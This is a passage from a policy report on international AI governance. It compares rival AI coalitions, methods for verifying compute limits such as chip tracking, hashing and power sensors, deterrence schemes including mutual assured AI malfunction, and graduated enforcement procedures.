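| **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** | 29 signatories, including China, Russia and Brazil | A council that can decide by a two-thirds vote, on civilian AI only | A founding treaty, signed in July 2026 |
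| **Pax Silica** | 25 signatories by August 2026, led by the United States | None that bind members | Supply-chain projects and working groups |
| **Carolina Principles** | All G20 members, including China | None | Ministers' endorsement, in September 2026 |

The summits gained signatures as their focus moved away from safety. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, companies also made pledges. In Paris in 2025, the hosts focused more on investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which required little of them. Barrett's argument roughly predicts this pattern.

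The network of safety institutes has done more technical work, but its members depend on what companies agree to show them at home. The American institute tests models from five leading developers before release, under voluntary agreements. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The UN panel comes closest to what its designers intended. It found that methods for controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities, and warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This may help both Washington and Beijing accept the findings, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation has to start with a shared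 view of the risks.

WAICO is the only body in the table with a treaty of its own. The functions Magliveras lists include matching supply with demand for AI, training officials and aligning technical standards, and none would limit what a developer may train. If all 29 signatories joined, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could carry a decision. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that the organisation would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which experts thought WAICO was largely for show and had few African members. The claim about African members looks wrong, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African signatories.

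Pax Silica brings together many of the countries an AI agreement would need for leverage over chips. South Korea and Japan were among the seven founders, the Netherlands and the EU joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica's purpose is to protect supply chains, and it sets no safety conditions. In November the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Washington also plans to work with Panama's ports and customs to test a system for certifying where chip shipments come from. A similar system could later help inspectors track chips, though nobody has proposed it for that purpose.

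The Carolina Principles have the widest support among major powers and are the least demanding. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that they call on countries to avoid creating new regulators for AI. The text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) has no such clause and never mentions AI by name. Ministers agreed to rely on existing rules where possible, to limit new regulation to problems that existing laws can't handle, and to consider what would be lost by delaying a technology. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that loss of control could count as one of those new problems. That reading is possible, but G20 leaders are due to consider the principles in December and could adopt them without accepting it.

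### Whether rival clubs help

A club can make a wider agreement easier to reach. Its members learn to work together, and two organised groups might negotiate more easily than 50 separate governments. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics call the group unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best placed of its kind.

Competition between clubs also makes it easier to stay outside either one. In the example with 20 countries, if a rival club could replace half the trade that an outsider loses, the penalty would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. A country would then benefit from joining only after 18 others had joined, instead of 14. With a penalty below about 0.08, countries would leave even a treaty that everyone had signed.

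The two clubs are already competing for members. In August, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter for the 35 countries that signed a statement on AI opportunities at the Pax Silica summit in June. The letter would tell them to choose between the American coalition and China's. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the November declaration an "exclusive small circle". The division is not yet complete, since Kazakhstan has signed the founding documents of both clubs.

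For now, the rivalry probably hurts the prospects for restraint more than it helps. Each club attracts members with chips, investment or training, and neither asks them to make AI safer in return. If Pax Silica's members made access to chips depend on safety rules, and offered the same terms to countries outside the group, it would look much more like the Montreal Protocol.

### What other states want

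Most governments outside the two leading countries are more worried about being left behind than about losing control of AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

They also want access that nobody can suddenly withdraw. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreigners, including those from European allies, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore was a founding signatory but is among the countries that need licences under the American rule of November 2026.

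China has made its offer with these complaints in mind. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine reports in *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative* that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Asia Times argues that many of these countries have had few chances to shape AI rules, and that WAICO's offer meets a real need.

Joining a club can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

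These demands give the United States and China something to offer if they ever agree on limits. The two countries could guarantee others access to AI models and computing power in return for accepting certification and inspection, much as the IAEA's founders offered help with nuclear energy. The guarantee would be more credible if both gave it, because a country that lost access to one supplier could still turn to the other.

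## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Neither the United States nor China would slow down without good evidence that the other had also slowed down. But inspectors who see enough to provide that evidence may also learn enough to help their own country win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

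### Transparency against security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret, and a second could attack it, build up its own forces or offer it a deal. Monitoring under a deal must make cheating likely enough to be exposed that the first state won't try it. It must also reveal so little else that the second state wouldn't gain by using what it learned to attack.

Suppose a secret effort has a chance λ of succeeding in each period, and monitoring has a chance t of exposing an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. Cheating costs k, and success brings a gain of G compared with being punished. The deal saves the two states S between them, all of which the monitoring state could offer as a reward. Leaving out the discount for one period's delay, the first state complies if

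[λ + (1 − λ)t] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left-hand side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is its expected gain. With the invented values S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, monitoring needs at least a 33% chance of exposing the effort in each period. If the state can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the required chance rises to 88%. The monitoring state might learn so much from inspections that thorough that it would rather attack than keep the deal, in which case no level of monitoring would work. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

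Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count without the permission of the country that owned them.

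How severe the trade-off is for AI depends on what inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which might require them to search many military bases. Counting chips is like checking the plants, but finding out what the chips are computing is more like searching the bases, because chips in the same building may also run military programs.

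Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also harder to protect from inspectors than missiles are. Weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it has the model.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in it, and find that states failed to agree on limits for almost all of them.

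A technology can become easier to control as its uses diverge. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

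Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with it instead of what they possess, though a breach might then go unnoticed until it had caused harm. Their argument is convincing for drones and other weapons that use AI but weaker for frontier training, because inspectors enforcing a cap on every large training run wouldn't need to know whether a run was civilian or military. The problem would return if governments exempted some uses or refused to open military data centres.

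In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can't yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

### What inspectors need to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that countries declare their large data centres and how they use them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

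- The declarations describe the work truthfully.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Declared data centres do no undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will look for whichever of these is hardest to check, so strong checks on the other three won't stop it. The next table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness | What the inspector learns |
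|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip tracking** | Where chips go after they leave the factory | Chips from secret factories, and many older ones | Possible with existing methods, but tracing old chips is hard | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| **Satellite images and site power use** | Large buildings, heat and heavy electricity use | Disguised sites, and what the chips compute | In use, without the other country's consent | Little beyond what is visible from outside |
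| **Rerunning declared training** | Whether the declared code and data produce the claimed model | Undeclared work and some forgeries | Needs research | Only a pass or fail, if the computers doing it are secure |
| **Workload records** | Whether chips did only the declared work | Small amounts of extra work | Early versions and pilots | Coded records or power readings, but a dishonest device could spy |
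| **On-site inspection** | Chip numbers, tampering and hidden rooms | What the software does, and sites nobody suspects | Well established for nuclear sites | Building layout and any secret equipment nearby |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Any breach that staff know about | Projects run by a few loyal people | Could start quickly | Whatever staff disclose, including trade secrets |
| **Intelligence** | Possibly any breach | Well-guarded projects | In use | Potentially anything, with no limits set by the host |

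*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups verification methods by whether a country can use them alone, needs access to the other country's territory, or needs an agreement about hardware. Methods a country can use alone are the easiest to start with, but they show little about what happens inside a data centre.

### Finding the chips

To track chips, inspectors could choose some at random from a factory's records and ask to see them. If a country had diverted 1.5% of its recorded chips, the share that Plan A assumes each side could hide, a random sample of 200 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Inspectors would also need to see broken chips, since a country could claim that a missing one had failed. The method works much less well for chips sold before the records began.

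Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, but Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement, because a country could put chips underground or spread training over many small sites. However, hiding a data centre usually takes more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues describe ways to check a computation without showing it to a foreign inspector. In outline, the process could work like this:

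1. Equipment in the data centre records hashes, short codes calculated from the data and programs that the chips use. Nobody can practically recover the data from a hash, but any change to the data would produce a different hash.
2. Inspectors later pick some of the recorded work at random.
3. The developer sends the original data and programs to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
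4. Computers there check that the material matches the hashes, rerun part of the work and report only whether it followed the rules.

The AI chips themselves could make the records. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their private data without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If the chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

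Separate devices could check compliance instead, such as network taps, which copy or hash the data passing along a cable, and sensors that measure each chip's power use. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. The most thorough taps would require redesigned hardware around the chips, precise monitoring could take millions of devices, and nobody has fully worked out how to infer from outside what a chip is doing. Several months therefore seems realistic for a prototype but optimistic for a system that two rivals would trust.

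Work in 2026 was mostly at the prototype stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system that taps a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns their work. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and publishes both failures and successes.

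Other researchers are studying power readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of measurements from H200 chips that includes cases of training hidden inside work declared as serving users. A reliable way to detect such training would help enforce a halt that still let companies sell access to existing models.

Proving how a developer trained a model remains harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include rerunning declared work. Cameras can show that nobody has moved or opened a machine, but not what it is computing.

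### Asking people

Staff could reveal a breach that machines missed. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. An agreement could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors and reward them for reporting a breach, while limiting the inspectors' questions to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think these programmes could start sooner than the technical methods, but can't say how well they would work. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few people it watched closely, and the number of potential witnesses will also fall as AI takes over more of the research.

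However, AI could make inspection less intrusive. Human inspectors can follow up a suspicious result, but they remember what they have seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the same job and then have their memories wiped. Both countries would first have to trust the agents, which is difficult when the agreement exists partly because people don't yet know how to make AI reliable.

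### How imperfect checks combine

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. The table below gives invented probabilities that each check would expose a breach within a year. The totals assume that the checks are independent, meaning that escaping one makes a project no more likely to escape another.

| Check | Hidden data centre | Secret work in a declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | 50% | – |
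| Satellites and site power use | 30% | – |
| Power sensors on chips | – | 30% |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | 20% | 20% |
| Intelligence | 40% | 20% |
| **At least one check succeeds** | **83%** | **55%** |

A hidden data centre escapes every check with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 17%, so the chance of exposure is 83%. But a government choosing how to cheat would use a declared data centre, where the chance of exposure is only 55%. This equals about 0.067 findings a month, roughly what Gan's example requires two years into a pause. Better satellites wouldn't help detect cheating at a declared data centre, but network taps with a 60% chance of exposing it would raise the total chance of exposure to 82%.

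Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A small, disciplined team might escape interviews, whistleblowers and foreign spies for the same reasons. If the weaker checks caught only projects that the best one would also catch, the totals would fall to 50% and 30%.

More checks also bring more false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If each of four independent checks gave a false alarm in 5% of years, a compliant country would face at least one accusation in about 19% of years. Inspectors would need a way to investigate an alarm before either government acted on it.

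### A joint experiment and a treaty without inspectors

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it by the late 1980s. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had broken the limit. They wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb, while Soviet officials preferred instruments that recorded the shock waves from farther away.

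In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment let both sides test the methods before they had to rely on them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no verification regime. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. These objections match Coe and Vaynman's two requirements.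 Members exchange information to build confidence, but Harack and colleagues note that these exchanges aren't meant to verify compliance.

An AI agreement would be harder to check than the limit on nuclear tests, where scientists had to measure one number at a known place and time. It should be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, whereas a weapons laboratory can use ordinary equipment. Before agreeing on any limits, the United States and China could follow the 1988 example by testing taps and sensors on each other's computers, using a model that neither minds the other seeing.

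### Will better algorithms make chip counts useless?

AI's advantage over biology may not last. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, but Baker and colleagues' methods apply to thousands of chips working for months. Sensors would also become less useful, even if their accuracy stayed the same. If they left 5% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips unaccounted for, that would be the work of 5,000 chips, which two years from now could do what 45,000 can do today.

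Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement based on computing power could keep a particular capability out of reach forever, but argue that verification can still cover the most advanced systems, which use the most chips, and give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. Better algorithms help large projects too, so a small secret project would usually stay behind. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production and the large experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms.

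Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. Their proposals therefore cover small data centres as well as large ones. This makes the proposals harder to evade but extends inspection to many more organisations.

The reply works best for an agreement that lets the permitted frontier keep rising, as Plan A does for much of its duration. It is much weaker for a long halt, because a secret project that kept improving would eventually overtake a frozen frontier. The research limits in MIRI's draft would slow such a project, but they bring back the problem of secrecy. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's work, but to enforce research limits they would have to learn what scientists were studying.

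## Deterring a breach and answering one

Inspectors can report a secret project but can't stop it, so the government that receives their report has to act while a response can still work. A rival that expects a weak or late response has less reason to comply. If a breach could bring a large and lasting advantage, the other side may be tempted to attack before it has proof of one.

### Why a sudden shift in power can lead to war

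In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement should leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem described earlier, which arises when one state will soon be much stronger than the other.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war, including disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. AI is one such source, because a government that lets its rival continue training will face a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

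The numbers in this example are invented. Two states share benefits worth 1 a year. Each values benefits 10% less for every year it has to wait, so all the benefits, from this year onward, are worth 10 in total. One state is about to fall behind in AI. If it fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning everything and loses 1 in the fighting, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, and both would prefer it to war.

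Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 20% next year. Fighting then would be worth only 1, so its rival would have no reason to offer more than that. The rival can credibly offer at most all of this year's benefits, worth 1, plus next year's settlement of 1, which is worth 0.9 today. The total is 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

| Situation | Value of fighting now | Best credible offer | Result |
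|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% in one year | 4.0 | 1.9 | Attack |
| The same fall, spread evenly over five years | 4.0 | 4.06 | Peace |
| The fall takes one year, but war costs 5 | 0 | 1.0 | Peace |

AI could produce the situation in the first row if automated research turned a small lead into a very large one within months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had such an advantage. One possibility is to train American models never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor model that lacks this rule. But Washington might not want to constrain itself, and Beijing would have to verify the training.

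Public statements can make the fear worse. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The state in the lead might also start a war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might fight to secure AI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival.

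There are good reasons to doubt that AI will lead to a major war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, which is closer to the second row. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, the United States and China belong in the third row, since each would lose far more in a nuclear war than it could gain. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and make better use of it.

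These arguments apply less strongly to small attacks. A cyberattack or deniable sabotage harms the attacker much less than a war would, and Mueller considers such limited actions harder to deter. They could also escalate.

### Responses short of force

Brundage argues in the same collection that rules are more credible when governments have a range of possible responses, each with a clearly specified trigger. A government whose only response was war would probably overlook most breaches.

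The mildest response to a breach is to resume development. This needs no allies, and the threat to do it is credible whenever falling behind looks worse than racing. The threat is weaker if racing is so dangerous that the victim would rather tolerate the breach, as in the highest-risk version of Gan's model. It also fails if the violator is too far ahead to catch. The victim could limit the damage by advancing only as far as the violator has and then stopping again, which would remove the violator's gain without ending the agreement.

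If benefits arrive continuously, a government can stop them within days and restore them just as quickly. Threatening to withdraw them has little effect on a party that expects to win the AI race, or to lose the benefits whatever it does. Shared safety research is a poor benefit to withdraw, because a rival that becomes less careful endangers everyone.

Sanctions could include tariffs, limits on financial transactions and visas, or a full embargo. They are most credible when many countries join and can bear the costs, conditions that would be difficult to meet against an economy as large as China's or America's. Their record is disputed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted about 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, but Robert Pape re-examined those successes in 1997 and accepted only five. These counts may understate the effect of threats, because a government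 that gives in to a threat never faces the sanctions. Even so, sanctions that take years to work would be of little use against a breakout that could succeed in months.

Denying chips would hinder the secret project more directly. Brundage suggests making access to new chips depend on compliance, and possibly building in remote off-switches to use after a confirmed breach. The threat is credible if the supplier can replace the lost sales and other suppliers cooperate. But a cheater could stockpile chips beforehand, and China is unlikely to install chips that the United States could turn off. If the United States broke the agreement, China couldn't deny it advanced chips, though it could restrict rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

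The most severe response is to threaten the offending project itself. Brundage distinguishes a coalition's threats against a state that has broken well-defined safety rules from a pre-emptive strike where no such rules exist. The threat is most credible when the danger is clear and imminent and many countries agree that it is. It may still fail to stop the project. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

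A threat to respond in kind may not be enough either. As Mueller observes, a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry to damage the leader's. A harsher threat might deter that state but would be harder to believe.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that losing control of the system would endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should make a bid for dominance.

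The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's project before anyone can use the result, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore doesn't require a state to survive a first strike, or its rival to know who carried out the sabotage.

States could make the regime more stable by discussing which projects they would consider intolerable and agreeing on a ladder of responses from mild to severe. They could also build data centres away from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that only a major attack could disable them, and develop ways to verify each other's conduct. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

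Delaney separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM depends on several uncertain conditions.

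### Criticisms and replies

One weakness of deterrence is that red lines are hard to draw, because AI can take over research gradually. A developer could approach full automation without taking any single step that seemed to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is.

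This reply is convincing for a sudden event such as a national blackout, but less so for a gradual process already under way. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends drawing the line earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could then see a breach sooner and would have more time to respond, but they would also give up some useful AI.

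Rivals may also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is about to pull ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Rivals can miss real advances too. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because much of the progress came from better algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centres.

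Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race itself. They expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards inspections. MIRI considers an earlier version of this argument circular because a state would need a credible threat to gain access, but can't credibly threaten to punish breaches it can't detect without that access. An agreement that began with inspections would avoid this problem, and governments could keep sabotage as a last resort against a member that expelled the inspectors.

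It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild damaged data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that trying to protect them would slow a rival's research and reveal its intentions.

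A MIRI author reports that in a small sample of war games, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. A delay might allow time for talks, but it would be less likely to deter a government that expected a permanent victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

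The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so the threat of one might deter the sabotage. Mazarr quotes the RAND critics' warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

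Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early, limited attacks would show a rival where the line was and give it a chance to back down. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM doesn't need attribution. A rival that doesn't know who damaged its data centre, or thinks the damage was an accident, can't learn anything about anyone's red lines.

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence, and make their societies and data centres more resilient. This should reduce the danger of a hasty strike, but it would help little if one side did make a bid for dominance. MAIM is meant to deter such a bid, but it requires states to leave their projects vulnerable, and weak security could also let in thieves or terrorists.

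MAIM is more plausible as a description of what a desperate government might do than as a way to enforce an agreement. Even so, the possibility of sabotage gives both sides a reason to prefer inspections and milder penalties.

### False alarms and disputed violations

An agreement can collapse even if nobody cheats, because a false alarm can be mistaken for a breach. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times. In one 1983 case, the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the five missiles on his screen weren't real, a judgement that an automatic response would not have allowed.

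False alarms are a bigger problem when cheating is rare. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of cheating in any given year. In the earlier illustration, monitoring had a 55% chance of exposing a breach at a declared data centre and a 19% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant country. Over 1,000 years, it would produce 55 correct accusations and 171 false ones, so about one accusation in four would be right.

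Suppose a follow-up inspection confirms 80% of real breaches and 5% of false alarms. That leaves 44 correct accusations and about 9 false ones, so five out of six are right. A country that always complied would then have a 91% chance of getting through ten years unpunished, compared with 12% if every accusation brought punishment without an inspection. But 11 of the 55 detected breaches would escape punishment, and the inspection would use up part of the response window.

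Sometimes both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. In 1983, American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but Soviet officials said this one was for tracking objects in space. The two governments argued for six years, partly in the treaty's joint commission, until the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

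In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the treaty ended in 2019. A joint commission gives governments a place to settle disputes but can't make them willing to do so.

An AI agreement couldn't survive a six-year dispute over an alleged breach if a breakout might succeed within a year. The rules should therefore define as many breaches as possible by things inspectors can count, such as missing chips or unapproved training runs. They should also require repeated small breaches to be added together, so that a party can't gain a large advantage through steps that are each too small to punish.

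### A graduated procedure

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Most gave first offenders a small penalty and increased it for repeated or serious offences. The small penalty showed that someone was watching, but did not drive out people who had made a mistake or faced an emergency. These communities could survive an undetected theft of water, but an AI agreement might not survive one successful breakout, so its procedure would have to move faster and allow governments to skip steps if the danger was severe.

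The timetable below is an illustration made for this text.

| Stage | What starts it | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private question** | An unexplained reading or a missing chip | The accused explains, and stops the disputed work | One week |
| **Joint inspection** | No convincing explanation | A team from both countries examines the site | Three weeks |
| **Reversible penalties** | Refusal to stop work or admit inspectors, or a confirmed minor breach | The other side withholds benefits and new chips | Until the accused corrects the problem |
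| **Serious penalties** | A confirmed major breach, or repeated minor ones | Sanctions, and enough development to cancel the cheat's gain | Reviewed every month |
| **Suspension** | The breakout continues | The other side stops observing the limits and consults its allies about further action | Until both agree to return |

Stopping the disputed work at the first stage matters most because it gives inspectors time without letting a cheat move ahead. It also helps distinguish compliant countries from cheats, since a compliant country loses a few weeks of work on some of its machines, while a cheat has to interrupt its breakout. A refusal would not prove guilt, because the machines might be running a military system that the country can't safely turn off. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring countries to keep such systems on separate, declared machines.

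False accusations need a penalty too, or a government could use them to slow its rival or look for secrets. The accuser could pay for the lost computing time if the inspection found nothing, and each side could request only a limited number of inspections a year. But if the penalty were too high, governments might ignore real warnings.

Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's verdict on its conduct. A panel that included experts from other countries could establish the facts and leave the response to governments. Another model is the World Trade Organization, whose arbitrators can limit a country's retaliation to the amount of trade it has lost. The harm from a secret training run would be harder to measure, but a panel could estimate how many months of progress the cheating side had gained and allow the other side to advance by the same amount.

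## Bringing firms in without breaking competition law

Private companies train most of the world's leading AI models, so governments that agree on limits will need those companies to comply. Companies could also start to slow down before governments agree. In the United States, however, rivals that jointly hold back their products may be breaking competition (antitrust) law.

### What makes developers more likely to cooperate

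Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI companies have weaker incentives to be careful than companies in most other industries. Customers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from a failure could fall on people who never bought it. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but regulation, lawsuits and customers' expectations keep their safety standards above a minimum. AI companies face less of this pressure, so each may cut corners on safety even if all of them would prefer that they all be careful.

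Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and these correspond to parts of the stag hunt described earlier. In that game, a player holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. The table, calculated for this report, shows how that threshold falls when one payoff changes by half a point.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
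|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Each expects the others to hold back | None | 50% |
| **Shared upside** | Joint restraint is worth more | 4 to 4.5 | 40% |
| **Low exposure** | Holding back alone costs less | 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| **Low advantage** | Racing alone gains less | 3 to 2.5 | 40% |
| **Shared downside** | A joint race is worse for everyone | 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

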